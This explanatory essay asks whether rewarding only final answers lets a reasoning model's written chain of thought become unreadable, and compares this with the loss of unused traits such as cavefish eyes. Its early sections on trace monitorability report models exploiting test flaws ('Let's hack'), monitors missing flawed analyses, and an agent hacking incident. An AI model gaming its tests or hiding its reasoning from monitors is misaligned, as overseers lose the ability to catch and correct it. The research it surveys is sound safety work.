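# Does rewarding only the answer let a model's written reasoning decay, as unused traits do in evolution?

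## What would it mean for readable reasoning to decay from neglect?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. These steps are called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and in most current models they are in something close to English or another human language. Models learn this language from the human writing on which developers first train them, but much of their later training, which makes them good at mathematics and programming, scores only the final answer. When an animal's surroundings change so that an organ no longer matters, natural selection stops keeping it in working order, and over many generations it may shrink or vanish, as the eyes of some cave-dwelling fish have. By analogy, a reasoning trace might slowly become unreadable if training doesn't reward readability. Whether it does is an empirical question,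 and the analogy could easily mislead.

### How a reasoning model is made

Developers build such a model in stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) attributes the readability of current models' traces to this stage, which leaves a strong "natural language prior", a tendency to use words in a trace much as people use them. In supervised fine-tuning, which usually comes next, the model learns to imitate example texts, including worked solutions. Because the trace is part of what it imitates, clear examples tend to make its own prose clearer.

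Reinforcement learning works differently. The model attempts a problem several times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number, and an optimiser adjusts the network's weights so that high-scoring attempts become more probable. Where a program can check the answer, as with a sum or a piece of code that must pass tests, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, gave one of the fullest public accounts of it. Its experimental model DeepSeek-R1-Zero skipped supervised fine-tuning and made 16 attempts at each question. The optimiser then worked out an "advantage" for each attempt:

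advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the whole attempt, both trace and answer, more probable, and a negative advantage makes it less probable. During training, the model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Suppose a model attempts 17 × 24 four times, with a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for any other. If two attempts are right, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5.

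| Trace | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, which makes 408. | 408 | 1 | +1 |
| 340 sit the, 68 ok lantern ok, of-sum now | 408 | 1 | +1 |
| 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 58, which makes 398. | 398 | 0 | −1 |
| lantern 340, 78 the the, sum | 418 | 0 | −1 |

An outcome-only reward depends on the final answer and ignores the trace. It gives the clear correct attempt the same credit as the garbled correct one, and the clear attempt with one slip the same penalty as the garbled failure.

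Besides rewarding correct answers, DeepSeek gave an equally weighted reward for placing the trace between designated markers. It also used a KL penalty, which discourages the model's output probabilities from moving away from those of a reference model. But the penalty was small (a coefficient of 0.001), and every 400 steps the developers replaced the reference with the latest version of the model. The penalty therefore slowed change without tying the trace to the language of pretraining.

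Outcome-only reward can favour clear writing, and the table does not rule this out. Suppose that half of a large group of attempts have clear traces, which reach the right answer 80% of the time, and half have garbled traces, which reach it 60% of the time. The mean reward is then 0.7 and the standard deviation about 0.46, so the clear attempts have an average advantage of about +0.22 and the garbled ones −0.22. Training now favours clarity, although the scoring program never looks at a trace. If the garbled attempts are also right 80% of the time, training favours neither kind, and if they are right more often than that, it favours garbled traces. Outcome-only reward therefore neglects readability only to the extent that readable and unreadable traces lead to right answers equally often.

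Some models do produce garbled traces. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, found that DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mix nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their traces, then return to coherent prose in the final response. Anthropic's Claude models were noticeably more legible. The change can also be subtler. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) includes a trace that a small Llama model produced after outcome-only training on school mathematics. The words are ordinary, but the model confuses the cost of a dog, which the problem never mentions, with the cost of grooming the dog. Changes like these, in wording or in what words refer to, are called language drift.

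### Three ways for a trace to fail

"Readable" is a loose word, and the evidence makes sense only if three properties stay apart.

Legibility is how well a reader, human or machine, can understand the trace. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, grade it from 0 (gibberish, or the wrong language) to 4 (easy to follow throughout). A trace can score well even if its reasoning is confused or wrong, provided a person can follow it. They grade completeness separately because a trace that no one can read may still contain every necessary step.

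Faithfulness is how well the trace reflects the computation inside the network that produced the answer, so it cannot be judged from the text alone. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call a step faithful only if the network's internal activations encode its content and that encoding contributes causally to the output.

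OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. Monitorability therefore depends on the monitor as well as the model.

Each of them can fail alone, as the same multiplication problem shows. Suppose the prompt for 17 × 24 comes with a sheet containing the answer key, the model copies 408 from it, and an observer wants to know whether it did.

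- **Only legibility fails.** The trace reads "vael 408 tirn". No reader can make sense of it, but in this model "vael" has come to function as "take from the key", so the trace does reflect what happened. A statistical classifier, fitted to thousands of earlier cases, has picked up the association and predicts the copying correctly.
- **Only faithfulness fails.** The trace reads "17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 58, which makes 408". Anyone can follow it, but those figures add up to 398, so this working cannot have produced the answer. The observer, who has also seen the sheet, notices the mismatch and correctly concludes that the model copied.
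- **Only monitorability fails.** The trace reads "Line 3 of the sheet gives 408, so I use that". The sentence is clear and true. The observer does not know that line 3 is the answer key, takes it for an ordinary multiplication table, and raises no alarm.

Li and colleagues found a real case of that last failure when they had a jury of three OpenAI models assess other models' analyses of security flaws in computer code. The jurors saw the code, the trace, the final answer and the reference answer. One trace contained the claim, in readable technical prose, that null characters inside a string would cause a buffer overflow, meaning the program would write past the memory set aside for it. All three jurors accepted this, but human reviewers rejected it because the string functions involved all stop at the same null character. Across the three models under study, the jury marked only 4 of 34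 incorrect analyses as incorrect. Clearer writing would not have helped much, since the jurors could already read the traces but could not judge them.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, treat readability, faithfulness and detection as a sequence in which each property fails if an earlier one does. This is a sensible rule for designing a monitoring system, but it is slightly too strict as a logical claim, because the classifier can predict from gibberish. A fall in one property also does not by itself measure the others.

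### Why overseers read traces

People who supervise AI systems want to know what a model is about to do and why, and its actions often reveal this too late or not at all. The trace can help because ordinary outcome-based training shapes it only through its contribution to the final answer. Korbak and colleagues compare it in this respect to the network's internal activations, and say it may therefore contain things that training would punish in an output, such as an intention to cheat. Models that exploited flaws in their tests have written "Let's hack" in their traces. The trace can also help because of how the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, is built. Information can flow from later layers back to earlier ones only through the text the model has written, so a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the trace.

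Losing readable reasoning would have practical consequences. Davies and Bearman discuss the hacking incident that involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They report that OpenAI said its trace-monitoring system would probably have caught the activity had it been running. They also report that OpenAI admitted GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was substantially harder to monitor than its predecessors.

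Korbak and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, warned in July 2025 that this kind of oversight was fragile. They observed that under the older way of training, nearly all the pressure on a model came from text that people had written or judged. Training that relies heavily on outcomes, they wrote, lacks that property and "might no longer incentivise legibility", especially if developers scale it up greatly. This was a conjecture, with some support from earlier work on language models that had drifted away from readable English. They also listed other dangers, including direct training on the content of the trace and new architectures that reason without text. Those would damage traces in other ways, so harm from them is not evidence of decay from neglect.

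### Selection, and what happens without it

Natural selection makes heritable variants more common when they help their carriers survive and reproduce. Much of this selection preserves genes that already work. Mutations keep damaging genes, but carriers of the damaged copies leave fewer offspring, so the working version stays common. Biologists call this purifying selection. Relaxed selection is the weakening or removal of the selection that had maintained a trait, as when a population moves somewhere with no predators and its defences are no longer useful. Genetic drift is random change in the frequency of gene variants in a finite population. For example, suppose a jar holds ten red and ten blue marbles. Someone draws a marble at random twenty times, each time putting it back and adding one of the same colour to a second jar. The second jar will hold exactly ten of each colour less than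 one time in five. If each new jar is filled from the last in the same way, one colour will eventually disappear.

Drift has no consistent direction, so it cannot explain decay by itself. The usual explanation adds mutation. Random changes to a complicated, working organ are harmful far more often than helpful, and without purifying selection the harmful ones can accumulate and spread. A trait may also have drawbacks, in which case selection actively removes it once its benefit is gone.

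Decay is not automatic when a source of selection disappears, because the outcome depends on whatever other selection still acts on the trait. Lahti, Johnson and colleagues (2009) write in *Relaxed selection in the wild* that the effect of a strong new source of selection can often be predicted directly, but that when such a source disappears "no clear prediction emerges". They generally expect a trait that has lost its function to reduce fitness somewhat and eventually decay, at a pace that varies widely. The review *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours* adds that a trait is more likely to be lost when selection acts against it than when selection for it simply stops, and that a useless trait may last a very long time if it reduces fitness only slightly.

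### The hypothesis in three parts

With these terms the hypothesis can be put as an argument:

1. Nothing in an outcome-only reward maintains the readability of the trace.
2. Traits that nothing maintains tend to decay.
3. So readability should decay as outcome-only training continues.

Readability here means legibility in the first instance. A parallel argument applies to faithfulness, but it needs its own measurements.

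The claim that nothing maintains readability covers all of training as well as the scoring rule. To support it, one would have to show that clear traces lead to right answers no more often than unclear ones, or that any such advantage fades during training. One would also have to rule out indirect effects that keep traces readable. Korbak and colleagues note that some of the same weights may produce both the trace and the final answer, so pressure on one can affect the other. If training keeps final answers in good English, shared weights might keep the trace in good English too. This would resemble pleiotropy in biology, in which one gene affects several traits.

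The claim that unmaintained traits decay needs evidence from biology on how often such traits disappear, and a reason to expect the same of neural networks. Training must have some equivalent of mutation. One candidate is "spurious drift" from the noise in reinforcement learning's updates, which OpenAI lists among the ways monitorability might fall. Another is hitchhiking, in which a neutral feature spreads because it occurs together with one that is selected. Training reinforces everything in a successful attempt, so an odd phrase that happened to be there becomes more probable along with the useful steps.

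The forum post *Vestigial reasoning in RL* suggests that written reasoning may also persist after it loses most of its function. It describes a model trained with rewards for approving or rejecting loans according to a hidden rule. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it followed the rule 99.5% of the time. When forced to answer immediately, it followed the rule 73.6% of the time, or 81.3% when the prompt no longer asked for reasoning. The post's author concludes that the reasoning was mostly vestigial and attributes the lost accuracy to the unfamiliar format. The drop could equally mean that the reasoning helped the model apply the rule. But if the author is right, reasoning can lose most of its function without becoming less readable, so the two kinds of decay are separate.

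Testing the prediction requires measuring the same model at successive points in outcome-only training and making comparisons that isolate neglect. Penalizing a trace's length or content is closer to selection against a trait than to relaxed selection, so traces that grow cryptic under such penalties would not show that neglect was enough. OpenAI tracked monitorability through two of its largest reinforcement learning runs as of December 2025 and found a rise in the early steps and no material decline. But two runs are few, OpenAI did not rule out a decline at much larger scale, and monitorability can hold steady while wording changes. A long outcome-only run in which legibility itself stayed level would be stronger evidence against the prediction. Even then, legibility might have lasted because clear writing kept helping the model reach right answers, or because keeping it had no disadvantage.

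## How do organisms lose traits they no longer need, and when do they keep them?

Biologists, too, often struggle to explain why a seemingly useless trait has lasted. Losses are just as hard to explain, because several processes can cause them, at very different speeds. Under plausible assumptions, a gene that no longer matters can stay intact for hundreds of thousands of generations, while a slightly harmful one can disappear in little more than a thousand.

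### Four routes to loss

Charles Darwin expected natural selection to shrink useless organs because doing so saves resources. His contemporary George Romanes thought they could also decay because selection had stopped maintaining them. Lahti and colleagues write that as late as the 1990s, most biologists assumed that useless traits were neutral and faded gradually. They review the roles of mutation, genetic drift, a trait's disadvantages and its genetic links to other traits, and report that most studies that looked for selection against a useless trait found it.

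Mutation pressure is the simplest route. Suppose mutations disable a gene with probability u per copy per generation, nothing repairs the damage, and a disabled copy neither helps nor harms its carrier. The expected share of copies that still work after t generations is

working share = (1 − u)^t ≈ exp(−ut)

If u is one in a million, half the copies have stopped working after ln 2 ÷ u, or about 693,000 generations.

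Genetic drift can leave a population with only disabled copies of a gene, but it does not speed up the average loss. If N animals each carry two copies, and mutation disables each copy with probability u per generation, an average of 2Nu disabled copies arise every generation. A new neutral copy has a 1 in 2N chance of eventually replacing all the others, because any of the 2N copies is equally likely to become their common ancestor. Multiplying the two gives u, so neutral changes take over at the mutation rate whatever the size of the population. This result holds even when other mutations in the same genome are under selection (Lanfear, 2014).

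A maintenance cost changes the pace completely. If losing the trait gives an advantage s, the odds of finding the loss variant (its share divided by everyone else's) grow by a factor of 1 + s per generation:

odds after t generations = starting odds × (1 + s)^t

For a variant to spread from 0.1% of a population to 99.9%, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers must grow almost a million-fold. With a 1% advantage per generation, that takes about 1,400 generations. Mutation alone, at a rate of one in a million per generation, would take about 6.9 million generations.

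Very small advantages make little difference, because chance swamps them. Selection outweighs drift only when s is well above 1/(2Ne), where Ne is the effective population size, meaning the size of an idealised population that would drift equally fast. The geneticist Motoo Kimura worked out the chance that a single new copy takes over. In an idealised population it is

chance of takeover = (1 − exp(−2s)) ÷ (1 − exp(−4Ne·s))

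When the effective population size (Ne) is 10,000, the threshold is 0.00005. A loss variant with a 1% advantage has about a 2% chance of taking over, roughly 400 times the chance of a neutral variant. If its advantage is only a tenth of the threshold, its chance is just 10% higher than a neutral variant's.

Some traits have drawbacks in every environment. Lahti and colleagues give the example of *Culex* mosquitoes that resist insecticide through an altered enzyme. The enzyme works less well in the nervous system, and resistant mosquitoes tend to be smaller, survive winter less often and get caught by predators more easily. Other drawbacks depend on the environment. Sticklebacks that develop bony armour grow more slowly in fresh water but not in salt water, so the armour became a drawback when marine sticklebacks colonised lakes. Sexual traits in asexual arthropods allow a rough comparison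 of harmful traits with neutral ones. *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours* reports that the female traits have generally shrunk more than the male ones, probably because useless sexual traits still harm females, while males are so rare that selection on their traits has almost no effect.

Organisms can lose a trait even if having it is not itself a disadvantage. When one gene affects two traits in opposite ways, selection for one damages the other, which biologists call antagonistic pleiotropy. For example, fruit flies bred to reproduce early become worse at surviving hunger and drought, and selection does not oppose that decline in a laboratory with plenty of food and water. A similar process may have contributed to the loss of eyes in cavefish.

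### Unused abilities in *E. coli*

Fossils and living species rarely show which route a trait took. An experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988 gives clearer evidence. It follows 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, descended from nearly identical ancestors. Each day researchers move a hundredth of every population into fresh liquid, in which glucose is the only food the ancestor could use. The bacteria go through about 6.6 generations between transfers. The ancestor could also live on many other substances, but the experiment never supplies them, so the genes for digesting them have been under relaxed selection for decades. Researchers can compare later generations with the ancestor because they keep frozen samples.

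Cooper (2000), in *Consequences of Ecological Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli*, tested two explanations for the loss of these abilities over 20,000 generations (Cooper and Lenski also published this work in *Nature*). If mutations that improved growth on glucose also damaged other abilities, losses should appear early, when the bacteria were adapting fastest, and affect the same abilities in many populations. If neutral mutations were accumulating, losses should come at a steady rate, differ between populations, and be much more common in three "mutator" populations, whose faulty DNA repair had raised their mutation rate about 100-fold.

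Cooper used commercial plates in which a dye responds to the cells' respiration, and got usable readings for 64 foods. By generation 2,000 the populations as a group had declined on 9 of them. The number rose to 16 by generation 10,000 and stayed there at generation 20,000. The mutators had declined slightly more than the others, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.199). Cooper concluded that antagonistic pleiotropy mattered more than neutral decay.

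A trait can also be lost by more than one route at once. All 12 populations lost the ability to digest the sugar ribose within 2,000 generations. Cooper found that the deletions responsible arose unusually often and gave a small advantage on glucose. They also spread by hitchhiking with more beneficial mutations in the same genomes.

Fourteen years later the measuring method itself came into question. Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, repeated the dye test and found that the evolved bacteria scored below their ancestor even on glucose, on which they had plainly improved. In 156 of 702 combinations of strain and food, the plates registered respiration although the bacteria could not grow. Leiby and Marx therefore measured growth directly, in samples from generations 20,000 and 50,000. Counting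 every combination of strain and food that had become faster or slower than in the ancestor gives a very different picture:

| Strains | Generation | Faster than ancestor | Slower, or no growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal mutation rate | 20,000 | 118 | 58 |
| Mutators | 20,000 | 47 | 41 |
| Normal mutation rate | 50,000 | 80 | 52 |
| Mutators | 50,000 | 39 | 115 |

At 20,000 generations, the bacteria had improved on unused foods more often than they had declined. By 50,000 generations, five of the seven mutator strains had become worse on nearly all of them, while strains with a normal mutation rate still showed more gains than losses. Leiby and Marx concluded that mutation accumulation was the main cause of decline. To check whether mutations had made the mutators' proteins unstable, they also grew the strains at 30°C instead of the usual 37°C, since unstable proteins tend to work better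 when cooler. The mutators recovered growth in 35 of the 61 cases in which they had lost it completely, compared with 6 of 23 for the other strains.

The disagreement depends partly on which assay is used and partly on which period is examined. In *The Origins of Specialization*, Cooper (2014) accepts that growth is the better measure and that the mutators' late decline came from mutation accumulation. But he attributes the early losses to antagonistic pleiotropy, and a simple calculation supports him. The ancestor acquires about one mutation per thousand genomes per generation. If every mutation were neutral, about two would have taken over in each population by generation 2,000 and twenty by generation 20,000, spread over the entire genome. So few random changes could hardly have disabled the same abilities in population after population. Slightly harmful mutations don't explain the losses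 either. The populations never fall below about five million cells, so drift can carry to fixation only mutations that reduce fitness by around one part in five million or less.

Neither study establishes what caused each loss. To find out, as Leiby and Marx point out, researchers would have to put single mutations into the ancestor and see what each one does. Still, the mutator comparison is good evidence that mutations can destroy an unused ability without selection favoring the loss. It also suggests that this effect is weak at ordinary mutation rates, since the normal strains kept or improved most of their abilities over 50,000 generations without these foods.

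### The loss of spores

When food runs out, the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* can turn into a spore, a dormant cell that resists heat, radiation and starvation. About 5% of its genome serves this process. Karakoç, Shoemaker and Lennon (2026), in *Evolutionary bioenergetics of sporulation*, estimate that forming one spore and reviving it takes about 9.2 billion molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, or roughly a tenth of the cell's energy budget. Several large groups of bacteria have lost the ability to form spores, and Karakoç and colleagues conclude that both neutral decay and selection to save energy contributed to the loss.

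Most of this burden falls only on cells that begin to form a spore, so the conditions of an experiment make a large difference. Maughan, Masel and colleagues (2007), in *The Roles of Mutation Accumulation and Selection in Loss of Sporulation in Experimental Populations of Bacillus subtilis*, studied five populations that had spent 6,000 generations in a glucose-rich broth that suppressed spore formation. Using simulations and regression, they found that mutation alone was enough to explain the decline in sporulation in four populations. The fifth was the only one in which they found evidence that selection had contributed.

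Spore formation can be lost that fast, compared with 693,000 generations in the single-gene example, because it depends on many genes, and damage to any essential one can stop it. If each gene copy has a one-in-a-million chance of being disabled per generation, a process with about 115 indispensable genes would fail in half of the cells within 6,000 generations. Estimates of how fast neutral loss happens still vary enormously. Karakoç and colleagues cite models that predict neutral loss of spore formation within about 100 million generations.

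Decline can be much quicker when bacteria do form spores but gain nothing from them. In *Phosphorelay changes and plasticity underlie the life history evolution of Bacillus subtilis* (2025), Sagarin, Ouanemalay and colleagues moved replicate cultures into fresh food 11 times. Spore production had fallen by the fourth transfer and continued to fall, and similar genetic changes arose in the different cultures. Such a rapid, parallel decline points to selection. Cells that had not formed spores could start growing as soon as fresh food arrived, whereas spores had to revive first.

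### Why a useless trait may last

Organisms sometimes keep traits they no longer need because the traits put them at little disadvantage, and a disadvantage can shrink over time. In a New England population of potato beetles, one of the disadvantages of insecticide resistance declined between 1999 and 2005, apparently because other genes had changed to compensate. Lahti and colleagues suggest that the same process has made drug resistance so little of a disadvantage for some malaria parasites that it may persist after the drug is no longer used. A long-established trait may therefore be harder to remove than a new one, even if neither is still useful.

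Other traits last because they still have some use. Asexual bushcrickets no longer need to hear a mate's call, but their hearing has survived in reduced form, perhaps because it warns them of bats. Lenski's bacteria evolved to grow faster on acetate, although nobody fed it to them. The cells excrete acetate themselves and may feed on it once the glucose is gone, so a researcher who knew only what went into the flask could mistake the ability for an unused one.

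A third explanation is that a useless trait can persist because it shares a gene with a useful one, so selection for the useful trait protects both. Lahti and colleagues call this buttressing pleiotropy, and they noted in 2009 that nobody had yet demonstrated it directly in a natural population. One way to look for this hidden protection is to compare the rate of DNA changes that alter a gene's protein with the rate of silent changes, which leave the protein the same. The ratio of the two rates, dN/dS, is near 1 when changes to the protein don't matter and below 1 when purifying selection has been removing them.

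Carlini, Satish and Fong (2013), in *Parallel reduction in expression, but no loss of functional constraint*, applied this test to *Gammarus minus*, a small freshwater crustacean of the eastern United States. Several of its cave populations, which descend independently from populations in nearby springs, have tiny eyes or none. The researchers examined two genes for opsins, the proteins that detect light in the eye. Cave animals expressed both genes much less, meaning their cells made fewer copies of the genes' instructions. For one gene, the difference was at least six-fold in all three pairs of populations compared. Smaller eyes explained part of this difference, but apparently not all of it.

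The DNA sequences had changed far less than the eyes. In a model that allowed cave and surface lineages to differ, the first opsin had a ratio of 0.15 in the caves and 0.28 on the surface, which gives no sign that constraint had weakened. The second had a ratio of 0.53 in the caves and 0.22 on the surface, which suggests some relaxation, although purifying selection still seems to have acted on it. Carlini and colleagues propose that the populations may have separated too recently for damage to build up, that the animals may still use some light detection, or that the opsins may have another function. The last is plausible because fruit flies use opsins to sense temperature and to hear.

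*Molecular evolution of anthocyanin pigmentation genes following losses of flower color* found that two of the pigment genes had dN/dS ratios about twice as high in lineages whose flowers had lost their anthocyanins (red, purple and blue pigments) as in pigmented lineages. The ratios were still below 1. Plants can also use anthocyanins in leaves and stems, so the genes can remain useful after the flowers lose their colour.

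Behaviour may last especially well because one nervous system supports so many activities. California ground squirrels near Lake Tahoe have lived without predatory snakes for an estimated 70,000 years. They have lost nearly all their resistance to rattlesnake venom but still recognise rattlesnakes and harass them by throwing sand. Arctic ground squirrels, whose ancestors have been free of snakes for an estimated 3 million years, show neither the resistance nor the recognition. The two species differ in other ways, so the comparison can't be used to calculate a precise rate of decay, but it shows that the parts of a single defence can disappear at different times. Lahti and colleagues suspect that recognising predators depends on many of the same parts of the nervous system as finding food and mates, which would protect it from being lost, while venom resistance has fewer other uses.

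### A song that became more elaborate

Relaxed selection can also make a trait more variable without reducing it. The Bengalese finch is the domesticated form of the white-rumped munia, a small Asian songbird. Japanese breeders have kept it for about 250 years, selecting for white feathers and good parenting but not for song. The biologist Kazuo Okanoya found that wild males sing their notes in a nearly fixed order, while domesticated males vary the order and sing more complex songs.

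The anthropologist Terrence Deacon uses the finch as a central example in *A role for relaxed selection in the evolution of the language capacity* (2010). In the wild, females need to recognise a male as one of their own species, which favours a standard song. In a cage, a breeder chooses the male's mate, so mutations that weaken the inherited bias towards that song do no harm. Deacon argues that learning and a wider range of brain areas could then influence what the bird sang. Miki Takahasi and Okanoya tested part of this idea by having wild and domesticated finches raise each other's chicks. Wild chicks learned wild song more accurately than domesticated song, while domesticated chicks learned both about equally well. We would expect this result if domestication had weakened an inherited bias.

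But relaxed selection may not be the whole explanation. Okanoya also found that females who heard complex songs gathered more nesting material than those who heard simple ones. Female preference could therefore have favoured complexity once unusual songs were no longer risky. Drift in a small captive population could also have contributed. The finch shows that a signal can survive and grow more elaborate after losing a major source of selection, but not that relaxed selection alone creates complexity.

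Relaxed selection commonly increases genetic variation. *Maladaptation in feral and domesticated animals* reports that both theory and molecular data support this link in captivity. Domesticated geese, for instance, have accumulated protein-altering mutations in genes for carrying oxygen, possibly because they no longer need to fly well.

More variation can make a signal less useful. Village weaverbirds in Africa lay eggs with distinctive colours that vary little within a clutch, which helps parents spot and throw out a cuckoo's egg. On islands without the cuckoo, introduced weaverbirds have evolved eggs with less distinctive and less consistent colours. Lahti and colleagues report that these birds can still recognise an odd egg as well as before, but they reject fewer foreign eggs because a foreign egg stands out less when the parent's own eggs differ from one another.

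### Can a lost trait return?

In the 1890s the Belgian palaeontologist Louis Dollo argued that an organism never returns fully to the state of its ancestors. Dollo's law is best understood as a claim about probability. Once the genes for a complicated organ have decayed, rebuilding it in the same form would take a long series of specific mutations, each unlikely.

However, a trait can stop appearing long before its genes decay, and it may then return quickly. Moose that grow up where people have exterminated predators are less watchful than other moose, but mothers who lose calves to returning wolves soon become vigilant, without any evolution. Even traits that have declined through evolution may retain some function. Cave mollies, fish that live in complete darkness, have reduced eyes, but in a lit laboratory they can still choose mates by sight. The mutator bacteria that resumed growing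 at 30°C had likewise kept more of their digestive machinery than their failure at 37°C suggested.

The chance of such a recovery falls with time and with the number of genes involved. If a trait needs k genes, and nothing else protects them, the probability that all of them still work after t generations is exp(−kut), where u is the mutation rate. At the earlier rate of one in a million, a single gene has an even chance of surviving 693,000 generations, and a set of ten has the same chance of surviving about 69,000. Charles Marshall, Elizabeth Raff and Rudolf Raff (1994), in *Dollo's law and the death and resurrection of genes*, estimated that silenced genes could plausibly be reactivated after half a million to 6 million years. They thought this impossible after more than 10 million years, unless another function had kept the genes working.

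That exception may explain why some lost structures seem to have reappeared. Carlini and colleagues list several, including the compound eyes of some ostracods (tiny crustaceans with a hinged shell) and the wings of some stick insects. The evidence for the wings comes from a reconstructed family tree and is open to dispute, because several lineages could instead have lost wings independently. Experiments on chicks give more direct evidence that old developmental pathways can survive. Birds have had no teeth for tens of millions of years, yet researchers have induced tissue from a chick's mouth to form an enamel organ, the part of a developing tooth that produces enamel. No living bird is known to have regained working teeth.

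## Why did cavefish lose their eyes?

Darwin expected natural selection to shrink most useless organs, but he made an exception for the eyes of cave animals. He could not see how eyes would harm an animal living in the dark, so he wrote, "I attribute their loss wholly to disuse". He believed that offspring could directly inherit the effects of disuse. Biologists have dropped that mechanism but kept a genetic version of the explanation, in which the eye decays through neutral mutations. However, eyes would also disappear if blind fish had an advantage in caves, or if some other change that helped fish in the dark also damaged their eyes. In all three cases the loss follows disuse, so we can't tell from the order of events which one happened. We would have the same difficulty with a model whose reasoning became unreadable during training that ignored readability.

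Biologists have studied the question most closely in the Mexican tetra, *Astyanax mexicanus*, a small river fish that has also colonised at least 30 caves. Cave and surface fish can interbreed, which lets researchers trace the differences between them to particular stretches of DNA. A cavefish embryo starts to grow an eye, and after a day that eye is only slightly smaller than a surface fish's. Then the lens cells begin to die and the retina stops growing, leaving the adult with only a cyst beneath the skin.

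### Damage in unused genes

If caves relax selection on sight and colour, genes that serve only those functions should collect harmful changes unusually fast, and they do. *Evolution of eye development in the darkness of caves* (Rétaux and Casane, 2013) describes a survey of one cave and one surface population of *Astyanax*. A high proportion of the genes with drastic protein changes in the cavefish worked mainly in the visual system. In the naked mole rat, which lives in dark burrows, about a tenth of 200 genes linked to vision no longer work.

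*A Splicing Mutation in mitfa is Involved in the Depigmentation of Cavefish* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines pigment genes in *Triplophysa rosa*, a pale, eyeless fish from China, and in a pigmented surface relative. It uses the ratio Ka/Ks, another name for dN/dS, which rises towards 1 as purifying selection weakens.

| Genes | Number | Cavefish | Surface fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| All genes compared | 9,986 | 0.292 | 0.259 |
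| Mainly for pigment | 17 | 0.547 | 0.251 |
| Pigment and other functions | 58 | 0.246 | 0.186 |

The ratio for genes that mainly make pigment was twice as high in the cavefish. For genes that also have other uses, the ratio did not differ significantly between the two species, as expected if those other uses protect a gene from decay.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated when the constraint on the pigment genes disappeared. Joined into one long sequence, the genes had a ratio of 0.413 in the cave lineage and 0.215 in the surface lineage. If the cave lineage spent part of its history at 0.215 and the rest at 1, the neutral value, then

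neutral share of its history = (0.413 − 0.215) ÷ (1 − 0.215) ≈ 0.25

A quarter of the lineage's 21.3 million years is about 5.4 million years. If some constraint remained after selection weakened, selection must have begun to weaken earlier than that.

This is good evidence of relaxed selection, but it doesn't show what removed the pigment or the eyes. Once an eye is lost, the genes it needed will decay, whatever caused the loss. A transplant experiment suggests this has happened in *Astyanax*. When researchers put a surface fish's lens into a cavefish embryo, the embryo grows an eye, but the fish can't see with it, probably because genes needed by the retina have also decayed. Rétaux and Casane propose that selection favoured some of the first changes to eye genes and that many later ones spread by drift.

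### The price of an eye

Darwin's argument depended on eyes being harmless in the dark. Moran, Softley and Warrant tested this in *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish* (2015) by calculating how much oxygen surface fish use in their eyes and the parts of the brain that process sight (National Geographic, *How This Cave-Dwelling Fish Lost Its Eyes to Evolution*, 2015). Vision used 15% of resting metabolism in a one-gram fish and 5% in an 8.5-gram fish, whose eyes and brain were smaller relative to its body.

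Eyes use more energy in the dark. Protas, Conrad and colleagues (2007), in *Regressive Evolution in the Mexican Cave Tetra, Astyanax mexicanus*, note that a vertebrate retina uses about 50% more oxygen in the dark than in the light. Its light-detecting cells also replace about a tenth of their outer discs every day, even if the animal sees nothing.

But a fish that saves 15% of its resting energy does not necessarily leave 15% more offspring. The saving matters most when food is short, and Charles Breder, who studied these fish in their caves from the 1940s, doubted that food was short there. Culver, Kowalko and Pipan (2023), in *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life*, reply that darkness makes food hard to find even where it is plentiful. They add that few researchers have measured how much food the caves contain. The energy measurements therefore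 show that maintaining eyes takes energy, but not how strongly selection favored fish that saved it.

### Eyes traded for taste buds

Eyes might also have shrunk because selection favoured another trait. The gene *sonic hedgehog* helps direct the growth of the head, and it is active over a wider area in cavefish embryos than in surface embryos. Yoshiyuki Yamamoto and colleagues found that extra hedgehog activity in surface embryos makes the eyes degenerate. In 2009 they linked the same activity to larger jaws and more taste buds, which could help a fish feed in the dark. In one experiment, surface fish carrying a copy of the gene with a heat-sensitive switch developed degenerate eyes or extra taste buds, depending on the temperature. Hybrids between cave and surface fish also tended to have either larger eyes or better-developed mouths. If selection favoured the mouths, eyes could have declined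 as a side effect (antagonistic pleiotropy), even if having them was no disadvantage.

The experiments show that hedgehog activity can produce this trade-off, but not that it drove the loss of eyes in caves. Gunter and Meyer (2013), in *Trade-offs in cavefish sensory capacity*, point out that none of the 12 DNA regions then known to affect eye size lay near the hedgehog gene, so the mutations responsible may affect earlier or later steps in the same pathway. Protas and colleagues found that six of the 12 regions overlapped with regions affecting jaws, teeth or taste buds. The six that did not overlap explained about 23% of the variation in eye size, compared with 9% for the others, so better feeding is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

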